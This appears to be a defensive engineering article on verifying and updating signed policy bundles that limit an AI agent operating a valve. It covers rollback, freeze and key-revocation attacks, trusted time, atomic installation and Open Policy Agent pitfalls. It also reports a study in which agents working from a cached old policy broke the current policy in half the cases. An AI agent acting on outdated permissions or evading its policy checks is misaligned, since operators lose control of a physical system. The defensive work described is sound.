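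These categories are too coarse for the scope check to distinguish a bundle that permits valve openings up to 60 percent from one that permits 100 percent, since both count as changing permissions. The operator could add a short list of requests that every bundle must deny, such as opening the valve to 95 percent, and have the station test the parsed rules against it before accepting the bundle. The list would have to be stored outside the bundle, with the same protection as the trust store.

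### Whether Microsoft has built the pipeline

ADR 0029 lists the loader as follow-up work. Its status is "proposed", which Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* defines as under review, while "accepted" means implemented.

The toolkit's release notes from June 2026 don't announce a loader for signed bundles either. In Microsoft's *Releases*, the notes for version 4.0.0 (1 June) mention ADR 0029 only under documentation, and those for version 4.1.0 (9 June) include new policy conditions but no such loader. *Recent updates for agt-policies* (2026), a feed from PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists an early version of Microsoft's new policy package on 2 June, with a one-line description that does not mention bundle verification. So as of early June 2026, the 17 steps were a design with no announced implementation.

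agentkernel has published working code for a much shorter sequence. Its verifier looks up the key that the bundle names, checks that the key is within its validity dates, verifies the signature with it, and then checks the bundle's expiry and version. The policy text remains unparsed throughout. But a bundle without an expiry time never expires, and the version check runs only if the calling program supplies a minimum. The verifier has no revocation list, so an operator has to withdraw a key by deleting it from the trusted set.

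### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested such checks with the knowledge packs on their Raspberry Pi 5. Each pack's manifest had fields like those of bundle 42 and also named the embedding model the pack needed. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that a program can search it. The device stored the current publisher key, an earlier key marked as revoked, and the sequence number of the installed pack.

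They compared two verifiers. The baseline accepted a signature from any key in the store and then checked the file hashes. The layered verifier used only the key that the manifest named, refused revoked keys, and also checked the sequence number, expiry and compatibility. Each verifier received eleven packs:

| Pack | Equivalent at the station | Baseline | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Bundle 42 arrives as intended | Accepted | Accepted |
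| Older pack | Somebody sends bundle 41 after 42 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Somebody sends a bundle numbered 42 again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Bundle 42 arrives in January | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for another embedding model | Rules for a different policy engine | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | A thief uses a withdrawn key | Accepted | Rejected |
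| Revoked key, manifest names the current key | The thief also changes the key identifier | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | An outsider signs with their own key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Modified passage | 60 becomes 100 in the data file | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rules from one bundle, data from another | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed, poisoned pack | The publisher signs a harmful rule | Accepted | Accepted |

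The baseline accepted six of the nine attacks, and the layered verifier rejected all nine. Both accepted the poisoned pack, as expected, since nothing in its manifest was wrong.

The extra checks added almost no time. On the valid pack, the layered verifier took a median of 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for the baseline. The files were probably already in memory, as they were in a related measurement of the basic check, and a first read from a storage card would take longer. Even so, a station that receives one bundle a week has no performance reason to skip a check. The tests did not include anything like Microsoft's log lookups or dependencies, which could take longer.

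Reissuing the current version can do harm if the publisher has signed two different bundles with that number. Suppose the publisher signs a bundle 42 with a limit of 90, notices the mistake and signs a corrected one with the same number. If the station accepts a version number equal to the installed one, an attacker can put the faulty bundle back. agentkernel's verifier accepts a version equal to the minimum, so a program that passes it the installed version number as the minimum has this weakness.

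A verifier that accepts only bundles numbered higher than the stored number would refuse the station's own policy at every restart, because the installed bundle's number equals the stored one. The verifier therefore needs to require a higher number when the station installs a bundle, and the same number and content hash when it reloads one.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe their results as showing that the device rejects these particular packs, not that its updates are secure in general. They also list five assumptions, none of which they tested:

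- An attacker cannot reset the stored sequence number. Restoring an old copy of the station's storage card would make bundle 41 acceptable again.
- Changes to the trust store and to the list of revocations are themselves authenticated.
- The device keeps a separate sequence number for each pack identifier.
- The device activates the same bytes that it verified.
- A crash cannot leave the device half updated. If the power fails after the station has saved the number 42 but before it has installed the bundle, it restarts with bundle 41 and rejects bundle 42 as a repeat.

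I would expect these assumptions to fail more often in the field than the nine checks themselves.

### A revoked key under another key's name

One of the nine attacks came from a bug in the researchers' own verifier. Their first version accepted a signature from any key in the store and then checked whether the key named in the manifest was revoked. Nothing ensured that these were the same key. In outline, the two versions compare like this:

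```
# First version
accept if any stored key verifies the signature
      and the named key is not revoked

# Corrected version
accept if the named key is in the trust store
      and the named key is not revoked
      and the named key verifies the signature
```

Suppose a thief has `bundle-key-2`, which the operator has revoked. The thief signs a bundle with it but names `bundle-key-3` in the manifest. In the first version, the signature check succeeds because `bundle-key-2` is still in the store, and the revocation check succeeds because `bundle-key-3` has not been revoked. The corrected version checks the signature against `bundle-key-3` alone, so the signature check fails.

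Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the bug during a review, added the case to their tests and reran all the update tests. A test that uses a revoked key and identifies it accurately would not have exposed the bug, because the first version handles that case correctly.

An implementer of ADR 0029 could make the same mistake. The loader checks the key against the operator's revocations in step 5 but doesn't establish which key made the signature until step 7. Microsoft does not specify where the fingerprint in step 5 comes from. If it comes from a label supplied with the bundle, and the operator has revoked a key without removing it from the publisher's list of accepted keys, a thief can use the revoked key under another label. The loader could prevent this by repeating the revocation check after step 7 with the fingerprint of the key that verified the signature. agentkernel avoids the problem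 by verifying the signature with only the named key.

### The gap between checking and use

A bad policy can get past a correct verifier if the policy engine loads something other than what was verified. Suppose the station's verifier opens `bundle-42.tar`, approves it and closes it, and the policy engine then opens the same path. Any program with write access can swap the file between those two steps, and an attacker can keep trying until one swap succeeds.

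The remedy is to read the file once and use that copy for everything. ADR 0029's loader hashes each file as it reads the archive and keeps the contents in memory. The engine takes its rules from that copy. Microsoft discourages unpacking to disk. If an implementation uses a temporary directory, it must restrict access to it and write the files only after every hash has matched.

Microsoft proposes two functions for verifying a bundle: `load_bundle`, which returns the verified policy, and `verify_bundle`, which takes a file path and reports only whether the bundle passed. A programmer who calls `verify_bundle` and then opens the file separately recreates the gap between verification and loading. The engine at the station should therefore accept rules only from `load_bundle`.

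The station should verify the bundle again at every start, because verification at installation doesn't protect the copy on disk from later changes. Microsoft also suggests a scheduled check that compares the installed files with the lockfile, to catch somebody editing a policy on a running machine.

Two programs can parse the same bytes differently. ADR 0029's loader parses the manifest and rewrites it in canonical form before checking the signature. Suppose an attacker takes the station's old bundle 41 and inserts a second `sequence` field with the value 99 before the real one. If the loader's parser keeps the last value, the rewritten manifest matches the text the publisher signed, so the signature is valid. If the program that compares sequence numbers keeps the first value, it reads 99 and accepts the old bundle.

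Microsoft requires the loader to reject duplicate fields in the rule files, and the loader needs to reject them in the manifest too. Signing the manifest's exact bytes also defeats an attack that inserts a duplicate field, because the insertion changes those bytes.

### Protecting the trust store

Anyone who can add a key to the trust store can sign a bundle that passes all ten checks. The simplest protection is to set file permissions so that only an update program can write to the trust store and the agent's account can at most read it. This stops a compromised agent from adding a key, but not malware with administrator rights.

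The loader logs the trust store's hash, but such an intruder could also alter that log if it stays on the station. The station should therefore send the hash to the operator at each contact, although malware in full control of the station could still send the old hash.

Once Microsoft adds signing for the trust store, the device is meant to verify the store with a bootstrap key, a public key installed during setup. This helps only if an attacker cannot also replace the bootstrap key, and a key kept in an ordinary file is no better protected than the unsigned trust store was.

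Verified boot can protect the bootstrap key. The processor stores a fingerprint of a public key in permanent memory and uses it to check the first program that runs at power-on. That program checks the operating system before starting it, and the operating system checks its own files as it reads them. If the bootstrap key is among those files, changing it makes the check fail. The trust store stays outside the system image, so the operator can add or withdraw a bundle key without replacing the operating system.

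Under verified boot, a worn storage card can fail the same checks as a tampered one, and someone then has to drive out to the remote station. Verified boot also doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old trust store, whose signature is still valid and which may list a key that has since been stolen. The trust store therefore needs its own sequence number, stored where swapping the card cannot reset it.

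A security chip can hold that number and the key that decrypts the storage card, and release the key only if the device has started the expected software. A thief who takes the card then cannot read or usefully edit the trust store on another machine. Once the station is running, the chip has released the key, so encryption does not protect the station from malware.

| Protection | Compromised agent | Malware with administrator rights | Person with the storage card |
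|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Stops it | No protection | No protection |
| Signed trust store, bootstrap key in an ordinary file | Stops it, if permissions protect the key | No protection | No protection |
| Signed trust store and verified boot | Stops it | Rejects a forged trust store at the next start | Rejects a forged trust store at the next start |
| Storage encrypted with a key in a security chip | No added protection | No added protection while running | Prevents reading and useful editing |

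These hardware measures can be worthwhile even though an intruder could turn the valve by hand. The next sensor report would show the valve in the wrong position, but an extra key in the trust store can go unnoticed for months, and the intruder can use it to send new rules without returning to the site.

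## Refusing old bundles and telling the time

The signature on bundle 41 will still verify in 2036, because verification uses only the manifest's bytes and the key, not the date or any bundle signed since. A stored sequence number lets the station reject an older bundle (a rollback), but it doesn't reveal that an attacker is withholding newer ones (a freeze), because the number still matches the last bundle the station received. To detect a freeze, the station needs a clock it can trust or a recent signed statement of which bundle is current.

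### Where to keep the sequence number

Restoring an old copy of the storage card resets a number kept in an ordinary file to its old value. Storing the number in separate hardware can prevent this. Many soldered flash chips contain a replay-protected memory block, a small area that accepts only authenticated writes. The processor and the flash chip share a secret key. Each write includes a code computed from that key, the data and a count of earlier writes, so a recorded write fails if somebody sends it again. For each read, the processor supplies a random number that the chip must include in its authenticated answer, so a recorded answer fails too. Only protected firmware should have the key, since malware that could use it could write a lower number.

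A security chip may instead offer a monotonic counter, which software can increase but never decrease. Some processors have fuses, tiny links that the device burns permanently, one for each increase. Fuses suit firmware, which rarely changes, but a processor with 64 spare fuses would run out after about fifteen months of weekly bundles.

| Storage | After somebody restores an old card | After a factory reset | On a replacement board |
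|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | The old number returns | The number is gone | The number moves only if the card does |
| Replay-protected block | No change | No change, unless the reset program rewrites the block | No history |
| Counter in a security chip | No change | No change, unless the reset clears the chip | No history |
| Fuses | No change | No change | No history |

A factory reset should preserve the sequence number. If it erases the number, anyone who can press the reset button can install any signed bundle that hasn't expired. A replacement board has the same weakness because it has never received a bundle. Uptane requires the installer of a new vehicle computer to supply a recent copy of the signed metadata, along with either the current time or a secure attestation of a recent time. At the pumping station, the technician should likewise load the current bundle and the time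 before connecting the valve. A spare board that has been on a shelf for two years needs both, even if somebody set it up correctly when it was new.

The station also has to keep the bundle's number after the bundle expires. Suppose the publisher issues bundle 43 as an emergency rule valid for one day. If the station deletes the number 43 when that bundle expires, an attacker can get it to accept bundle 42, which is valid for several more days. VMware describes a test for this mistake in TUF software, where the client has to use its stored timestamp file in the rollback check even after that file has expired.

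### When the stored number is too high

A thief with the signing key can sign a bundle whose number is close to the maximum. Once the station accepts it, every genuine bundle looks old. The Update Framework (TUF) calls this a fast-forward attack. Revoking the stolen key doesn't undo it, because the station still has the high number stored. TUF clients recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the publisher replaces the keys for those roles, which lets the numbering start again. A station that has burned the bundle's number into fuses can't reset it.

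A safer design keeps the bundle number in a file and uses the hardware counter to protect that file. Each time the station rewrites the file, it increases the counter, copies the new value into the file and authenticates the file with a key in the security chip. An old copy contains the wrong counter value, so the station refuses it. An update signed with the root key can still lower the bundle number, because the hardware counts only rewrites of the file.

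A bug can leave the wrong state in storage without any theft. OSV's *GHSA-76g3-38jv-wxh4* (2025), a public security advisory, describes a TUF client called tough that saved a new timestamp file even when it had failed a rollback check.

An honest publisher can also issue a sequence number that is far too high. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, RFC 9124) allows the publisher to use the date and time as the sequence number, so that several offices can issue updates without coordinating. The device must still treat the value purely as a number. If the signing computer's clock reads 2036 by mistake, the station will refuse correctly numbered bundles for ten years. The signing tool should therefore refuse to sign a number far above the previous one.

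### TUF's short-lived timestamp

TUF lets clients detect a freeze with a small signed file called timestamp metadata. This file gives the version and hash of the snapshot file, which lists the current version of the metadata describing the updates. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, the timestamp is generally re-signed with an online key at regular intervals and has a short expiry. A client may need to download only this file to learn that nothing has changed.

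The Update Framework specifies the client's steps:

1. Record the time once, and use it for every expiry check in this update. A slow download then can't make a file expire halfway through.
2. Verify the timestamp's signature.
3. Reject a version lower than the stored one. If the version is the same, stop without an error.
4. If the timestamp has expired, stop and report a possible freeze attack.
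5. Save the new timestamp, then fetch and check the snapshot and the files it covers.

Under TUF, the application decides how to respond to an attack. A program updater usually keeps the old version and warns somebody, but the station has to decide whether its agent may still move the valve.

Frequent signing requires a key on a networked server, where it is more likely to be stolen. TUF allows this because the timestamp key cannot authorise new content. A thief who has only that key and controls the station's downloads can keep presenting bundle 41 as the newest until another signed file expires.

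Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from a project for signing open-source software, calls these "heartbeats" "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and considers the threat they address fairly narrow. The need to keep renewing them also causes failures. On 13 June 2026, a user reported on the issue tracker of Joomla (2025), a program for building websites, that the updater had refused a new version because the remote timestamp had expired that morning. Apparently nobody had re-signed the file in time, and the problem had gone by 16 June.

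The criticism is weaker for a pumping station, where jamming a radio link is much easier than forging a signature and the blocked bundle may withdraw a permission. But a missed signing would also do more harm there, because a station that denies actions after expiry can no longer operate its valve, while a website whose update fails keeps running its old version. The publisher needs an alarm that goes off days before anything expires.

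TUF is mature. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, moved TUF to its "graduated" level in December 2019 (CNCF, *The Update Framework (TUF)*). Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a specification for distributing software tools, builds on TUF version 1.0.36.

### Expiry in SUIT and Uptane

SUIT is the Internet Engineering Task Force's work on update manifests for small devices. Its information model, RFC 9124, makes the expiry time optional but recommends using one where the device has a secure source of time and the publisher intends the firmware to expire predictably. A local clock counts as secure mainly if it never runs backwards, even across power cuts and firmware updates. A remote source has to authenticate its time and keep it within known bounds.

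One suggestion for a device without a trusted clock is to show the expiry date to a person, who usually knows what day it is. This protects against an attacker on the network. If the person holding the device may be the attacker, the device needs an online check instead, such as one against a trusted timestamp server.

They also make an exception for a product's end of life, when the last firmware should have no expiry so that devices keep working after the vendor stops issuing updates. This is riskier for a policy bundle, because an agent could keep its permissions when nobody is left to withdraw them. A publisher that is closing down could instead sign a last bundle that never expires but only allows the agent to read sensors.

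RFC 9124 describes what a manifest should contain, but it is informational and not a binding standard. IETF's *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (2026), which defines the file format built on RFC 9124, was still a draft in June 2026.

Uptane, now at version 2.1.0, requires every vehicle computer that takes updates over the air to have a secure source of time, but lets the manufacturer choose the source. The computer compares expiry dates with the current time or, if it has none, with the latest time that a trusted source has attested. In the fallback case, if an attacker blocks new attestations from reaching the computer, that time stops advancing and the metadata never expires. A device that relies on attested time therefore also needs a timer that runs between attestations.

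Each Uptane computer also sends a signed report of its installed software and the latest time it can verify, with a counter or random value to prevent replay. A similar report from the pumping station would let its operator detect many freezes well before the bundle expires. If bundle 42 is ready and the station still reports bundle 41 at the next two contacts, the operator has a warning within twelve hours. An attacker can also block the reports, but then the operator sees missed contacts.

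### Four clock failures

One calculation covers most clock failures. The station stores a "not earlier than" time, taken from the last signed time message it verified, and adds the time that has elapsed since:

```
at each verified time message:
    not_earlier_than = max(not_earlier_than, message.time)
    elapsed = 0
    save not_earlier_than and elapsed
every hour:
    save elapsed
at each restart:
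    elapsed = saved elapsed + 1 hour
    save elapsed
now = not_earlier_than + elapsed
```

The device measures elapsed time with a monotonic timer, which counts steadily from power-on and is unaffected by changes to the displayed date. Both stored values need the same protection as the sequence number. Accuracy is rarely a problem, because a timer that is wrong by 50 parts per million drifts by 43 seconds in ten days.

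Many small computers have no battery-backed clock, so they lose the date when the power fails. They restart in 1970 or at a date built into their software, and old bundles look current again. The stored time prevents this. The extra hour added at each restart covers running time that the station had not yet saved. Because the station saves the new total immediately, an attacker can't stop the clock by cutting the power every 59 minutes. A station without a battery-backed clock still can't count time spent switched off, so after a restart it should deny valve movements until it has verified a new time message. A storm that cuts the power may also take down the link, and the station would then keep denying valve movements until the link returned. A clock with its own battery is cheap and avoids most of the problem.

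A wrong clock must not prevent the station from fetching the update that would repair it. Fuchsia, Google's operating system for connected devices, starts with a "backstop" time, roughly the date of its software build. To connect securely, the device checks the start and end dates of the update server's certificate. It rejected certificates that started after the backstop, so if time synchronisation was also broken, it could never update again. Fuchsia's developers proposed checking certificates against the backstop and accepting those that start later. This lets through some expired certificates, but the device still verifies the software itself and refuses old versions. The station can do the same for its connection, provided it still checks the signature, sequence number and expiry of every bundle.

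Ordinary network time messages often have no authentication, so anyone on the path can send a false date. The station should use unsigned time only for display. To get a trustworthy time, it sends the operator's server a random number, and the server signs that number together with the time. An attacker can't replay an old reply because it would contain a different random number. The server can include the newest bundle's sequence number and hash in the same signed message, so the station also learns which bundle is current.

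A single server can still be wrong or compromised. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies a protocol for getting an approximate time from several servers, even when the client has no idea of the date. The client already has the servers' public keys, and each server signs its answer to the client's random challenge. The client derives each new challenge from the previous answer, which fixes the order of the replies. If a later reply gives an impossibly early time, the client has signed evidence that at least one server was wrong. The IESG, which approves the task force's documents, approved Roughtime as an experimental specification in March 2026. The document then joined the queue for final editing and publication.

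Someone with administrator rights might set the date back to keep bundle 41 valid after its expiry. The calculation above doesn't use the displayed date, so the change has no effect. The station should also record permanently that a bundle has expired, so that no later correction to the clock can make it valid again.

**A clock set forward.** A false date a year ahead stops a station that fails closed, and if the station saves that date as its "not earlier than" time, it stays stopped after the attack ends. The station should therefore let only signed messages raise the saved time, and should check each message against its own timer. If six hours have passed on the timer but a message puts the date a year ahead, the station should reject the message unless a second source agrees. A large jump may be genuine after a long power cut, which is another reason to have two sources. An update signed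 with the root key should be able to lower the saved time in case the station still accepts a false one.

### Bundles that outlive their dates

A correct clock helps only if the software checks it. Fairvisor's *Bundle Structure* documents a gateway that limits traffic to web services and loads its rules from a policy bundle. The gateway rejects an expired bundle at load time, but it keeps running a bundle that expires after loading. The operator can retire that bundle only by sending a replacement with a higher version number, which a freeze attack prevents. A gateway may therefore run for months on an expired bundle and then reject the same file after a reboot.

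Checking the expiry date on every request would add very little work. Fairvisor already does this for two emergency overrides in the same bundle, one that stops enforcing limits and one that disables the kill switches. Letting the main policy stay in force after it expires may be reasonable for traffic limits, where an old limit does less harm than an outage, but it would be a poor choice for controlling a valve.

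The gateway's rollback check is also limited. During a reload, it compares the new version with the one in memory and skips the new one if it is lower, recording the skip only in its debug log. The documentation does not mention storing the version number across restarts.

*Policy Bundles*, the documentation of a runtime for AI agents, describes an even weaker rule. The manifest has no expiry field. When an operator asks for the runtime's status, the runtime marks a bundle as stale and emits an event if nobody has updated the bundle for more than 30 days, but the agent continues as before. This warning is useful if somebody reads it and can act, but at an unattended station under a freeze attack, it may never reach anyone.

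The station's enforcement point should compare the calculated time with the bundle's expiry before every action.

### Choosing a lifetime for the station

Suppose the link to the pumping station can fail for ten days. The installed bundle may already be old when that happens. In the worst case, its age is one signing interval plus the six hours until the next contact. The outage then adds ten days, and the station may wait another six hours before it tries again. The bundle's lifetime therefore has to be at least:

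lifetime = signing interval + longest outage + 2 × contact interval

| When the publisher signs | Minimum lifetime | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 7 + 10 + 0.5 = 17.5 days | 18 days |
| Once a day | 1 + 10 + 0.5 = 11.5 days | 12 days |
| At every contact, automatically | 0 + 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 days | 11 days |

The one-week lifetime in bundle 42's manifest is too short. If the publisher signs exactly once a week, the old bundle expires just as the publisher signs the new one, and the station may have no valid policy for up to six hours, even with a perfect link. With weekly signing, the expiry date should move from 14 December to 25 December.

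The longer lifetime also helps an attacker. Someone who blocks the link just after the station installs a new bundle can keep that bundle's permissions in force for almost 18 days. More frequent signing reduces this to 11 days, but no schedule brings it below 10, because an attacker can imitate any outage that the station is designed to tolerate.

Setting different limits for different actions avoids this problem. In a paper on stale policy for AI agents, Mindburn proposes a maximum policy age for each class of action, longer for low-risk reading and shorter for writing, payments or deletion. The station's bundle could allow sensor readings and reports for the full 18 days but permit valve movements only if the last signed reply from the operator is less than 25 hours old. The valve would then stay available through three missed contacts, and a freeze could keep a withdrawn valve permission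 in force for at most 25 hours.

In a real ten-day outage, the agent could not move the valve for about nine days. If that is too dangerous, the operator can add a reduced permission for the rest of the outage, such as openings up to 30 percent. Mindburn recommends writing any degraded mode into the policy beforehand, since otherwise a "temporary outage" can turn into permission with no end date.

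## Replacing the policy of a device in service

The pumping station has to install bundle 42 while its agent is working under bundle 41. If the power fails at any moment during the change, the station must restart with one complete policy, either the old or the new.

### Installing bundle 42 step by step

The station keeps each bundle in its own directory, and a small pointer file names the bundle in force.

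| Step | What the station does | What a power cut leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | Saves bundle 42 beside bundle 41 | Bundle 41 in force and an incomplete file, which the station deletes |
| 2. Verify | Runs the ten checks | Bundle 41 in force; the station starts the checks again |
| 3. Compile and test | Loads the rules into a second copy of the policy engine and replays stored requests | Bundle 41 in force; the station goes back to step 2 |
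| 4. Switch | Holds new requests, lets the current action finish and replaces the pointer | A pointer to bundle 41 or to bundle 42, never a damaged one |
| 5. Record | Stores 42 as the highest sequence number, then releases the held requests | Bundle 42 in force with 41 still stored; the station verifies bundle 42 again and stores 42 |
| 6. Keep | Leaves bundle 41 on disk for diagnosis | Bundle 42 in force |

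The stored requests in step 3 should include some that every bundle must allow, such as reading a sensor or closing the valve, and some that every bundle must deny. A bundle that refuses everything would pass a test made only of denials. The second copy of the engine runs as a separate process, so if bundle 42 crashes it, the copy enforcing bundle 41 keeps running.

To make step 4 atomic, the station writes the new pointer to a temporary file and renames that file over the old pointer. On common file systems, a rename happens completely or not at all. The station must first force bundle 42's files from memory onto the storage card, because otherwise a power cut could leave the new pointer in place but lose the bundle. Each program also needs its own temporary file. *plugins/bundle*, a code change to OPA, describes two copies of the engine saving a bundle through the same temporary file. One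 could rename the file into place while the other was still writing to it, which left a truncated bundle.

The station switches to a new policy bundle only between actions, because a valve movement may take several commands. If the policy changed during a movement, the enforcement point could approve one command under bundle 41 and refuse the next under bundle 42, leaving the valve partly open.

Recording the number before the switch would risk the half-finished update described earlier, with bundle 41 in force and 42 already stored. With the order in the table, the station can sort out any interruption when it starts:

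```
n = sequence number of the bundle that the pointer names
if n > stored number: run every check, then store n
if n = stored number: run every check and compare the content hash
if n < stored number: refuse the bundle
```

If a hardware counter protects the stored sequence number, the station should write the new file beside the old one before it increases the counter. If it increases the counter first, a power cut at that point leaves only a file with an outdated counter value, which the station refuses. If the new file also contains the active bundle's hash, increasing the counter changes the policy and the sequence number together, so steps 4 and 5 become one.

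### When the station rejects an update

If bundle 42 fails a check, the station keeps using bundle 41, the last one it verified, until that bundle expires or the operator revokes it. If the station stopped at once, anyone able to send it a damaged file could shut down its valve. Bundle 41 needs a limit because an attacker could otherwise keep it in force forever by damaging every replacement.

If a bug in the station's verifier causes it to reject a good bundle, this rule lets the agent go on opening the valve fully for as long as bundle 41 remains valid, up to 18 days with the lifetime calculated earlier. The station should therefore report the rejection and its reason during the same contact in which it downloaded the file.

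Once bundle 42 is in force, the station may use bundle 41 only as evidence and must not return to it when bundle 42 expires, even if bundle 41 has a later expiry date. The agent runtime documented in *Policy Bundles* handles part of this well. It has a "current" slot and a "last-known-good" slot, neither of which changes when a bundle is rejected, and it never falls back by itself. The operator applies a new bundle by restarting the runtime, which first completes the requests in progress. But the runtime also lets an operator reload the older bundle by hand, which a device with rollback protection would have to refuse.

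### What Open Policy Agent does

When a download or verification fails, OPA keeps using its current bundle, as the last-verified-bundle rule requires, and reports the error. It has no built-in bundle expiry, so the enforcement point has to enforce that part of the rule.

| Event | What OPA does | What the station has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Download fails | Keeps the active bundle and reports the error | An expiry check before every action |
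| Verification fails | Keeps the active bundle and reports the error | The same expiry check, and an alarm |
| Restart with a saved bundle | Tries to load it | Checks of its sequence number and expiry |
| Restart without a saved bundle | Runs without a policy until a download succeeds | A rule that no answer means no |

OPA saves bundles only if the operator sets the `persist` option. According to Open Policy Agent, OPA then tries to load the saved copy at startup "on a best-effort basis". OPA doesn't compare sequence numbers, so somebody who replaces the saved file with bundle 41 brings back the old rules at the next restart. Open Policy Agent also says OPA doesn't save delta bundles, which contain only changes to data. If the operator had used one to lower the valve limit from 60 to 55, a restart would return it to 60 until the station received the change again.

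Without a saved copy, the station could spend six hours after a restart with no policy. According to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*, a program that requests a decision from OPA during that time gets a 200 success code and a response with no `result` field. The line `default allow := false` doesn't help, because it is in the missing bundle. The enforcement point has to require an explicit `true`, because if it blocks an action only when the result is `false`, it will allow everything.

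The usual health check, OPA's `/health?bundles` endpoint, can also mislead, because it reports only whether every bundle has been activated once. According to Open Policy Agent, later downloads don't affect the result, so a station whose updates have failed for a week would still look healthy. The `/v1/status` endpoint is more useful because it gives the active revision and the times of the last request and the last successful request.

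In 2024 a user asked for an option to stop OPA when a bundle fails to load. A reply in the discussion, *Flag to fail OPA runtime*, said this "does not seem appropriate" because OPA may have several bundles, and suggested that the calling program check the health or status information and decide what to do. That is reasonable for a general-purpose engine, but installing OPA with its default settings is not enough to make the station fail closed.

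Running several bundles also makes an atomic switch harder. Open Policy Agent (OPA) doesn't guarantee the order in which it loads them, and conflicting bundles can put it into an error state. OPA's documentation recommends combining policies centrally where possible. For the station, the operator would merge the valve manufacturer's rules into bundle 42 before signing it.

### Undoing a bad policy

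Suppose bundle 43 contains a typing error that prevents the agent from closing the valve. The operator wants bundle 42's rules back, but the station will refuse bundle 42 because its number is too low. Lowering the stored number would let the station accept bundle 42, but also every other old bundle numbered above the new value.

The publisher should instead copy bundle 42's rules into a new bundle, give it number 44 and a new expiry date, and sign it. The station processes this as an ordinary update. The publisher still has to run the current tests on it, because old rules may lack a later correction. For example, reissuing bundle 41 this way would remove the 60 percent cap, even though the signature would be valid.

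In ADR 0029, Microsoft applies the same principle to revocations. Nobody can withdraw a revocation, so a publisher who revokes a good bundle by mistake has to publish a new version.

### Stopping an update from weakening the rules

A signed update may remove a restriction without anyone noticing. The merge described earlier takes the union of deny rules (ADR 0029), so a second bundle cannot permit something that the first forbids.

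For example, the operator's bundle might explicitly prohibit valve openings above 60 percent, while the manufacturer's maintenance bundle permits any opening so that the agent can exercise the valve. The station then allows a request for 50 percent and refuses one for 80 percent, whichever bundle it loads first. If the manufacturer's bundle would delete the operator's prohibition or narrow its scope, the loader rejects the whole set.

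The union covers bundles that the device loads together, not successive versions of the same bundle, so the operator's bundle 43 could omit the prohibition that bundle 42 contained. Microsoft plans to compare successive versions in a separate management interface, where a person would have to look at the comparison.

Edge SkillGuard makes that comparison automatically. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents it for agents whose software rewrites its own instructions. The system enforces a fixed policy outside the model. Each policy has guards, which must all hold, and deny conditions, none of which may match. An automated update takes effect only if it keeps or tightens every existing guard and deny condition. For example, it may shorten a time limit or remove an entry from a list of accepted values. Any other change needs the owner's approval.

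The researchers' example is a policy for unlocking a front door:

| Condition | Installed policy | Update that passes | Update that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted evidence that the resident is there | Phone, camera or door button | Door button only | Also Bluetooth and Wi-Fi beacons |
| Age of that evidence | Under 30 seconds | Under 15 seconds | Under 120 seconds |
| House modes that block unlocking | Vacation, lockdown | Vacation, lockdown, away | Vacation, lockdown |

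The researchers gave this policy to six configurations of locally run language models and asked each for two tighter versions and two looser ones. The models complied all 24 times. The check admitted all 12 tighter versions and blocked all 12 looser ones, each in under 20 microseconds. It also blocked 140 looser policies that the researchers generated systematically.

The 12 blocked updates come from only two instructions, each given to six configurations, so they cover little of the variety of changes a model might propose. The result depends more on the logic of the check, which doesn't involve a model. The policy language is also narrow. Its seven operators don't include "at most", so the station would have to list the permitted openings, such as the multiples of 10 from 0 to 60. Shortening the list would pass the check, and adding 70 would fail. For rules in Cedar, the symbolic comparison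 tools mentioned earlier can handle a wider range of policies.

Such a check would block the repair in bundle 44, which loosens a rule that was too strict. The station therefore needs a way to recognise the owner's approval. One option is to require one signature for a stricter policy and two for a looser one. An operator could then restrict the valve at night without waking a colleague, but couldn't widen its limits alone.

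### Plans made under the old policy

Replacing the policy doesn't change what the agent has already decided to do. For example, the agent may decide at 11:58 to open the valve fully, which bundle 41 permits, but not send the command until 12:01, when bundle 42 has been in effect for a minute.

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how teams of AI agents handle a change of this kind. Each condition had 240 evaluations, and in 120 of them the current policy authorised an action that the task required. The researchers counted the actions that violated the current policy and the authorised actions that the agents completed.

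| How the agents worked | Violations of the current policy | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on a cached copy of the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the current policy before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it, and a gate checked the proposal's policy version and record of origin | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Half the test cases forbade the action, so the violation rate of one half probably reflects the test's design and not how often agents in service would break a new rule. The comparison between the rows is more informative. Agents working from the cached policy also missed every action that the new policy allowed. Rereading the policy fixed nearly all of these errors. The gate removed the last violation but blocked 37 legitimate actions.

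In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave agents one chance to repair a proposal that the gate had rejected as outdated. The agents produced a new proposal every time, but none of the proposals met all the requirements, and the agents completed none of the 120 authorised actions. Agents that started again from the current policy completed all 120.

When the station switches bundles, it should therefore discard pending plans, give the agent the new rules and have it plan again. An error message and a single retry may not be enough. The enforcement point should also check each command against bundle 42's rules, whatever version the agent attaches to it. It then rejects the full opening at 12:01 but allows an opening to 40 percent that the agent planned at 11:58, which bundle 42 also permits.

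### Releasing to a few stations first

A bundle can pass every check on one device and still be wrong for every device that receives it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration update to its monitoring software on Windows computers "as part of regular operations" (*Channel File 291 Incident*, CrowdStrike, 2024). The update crippled millions of machines (The Hacker News, 2024).

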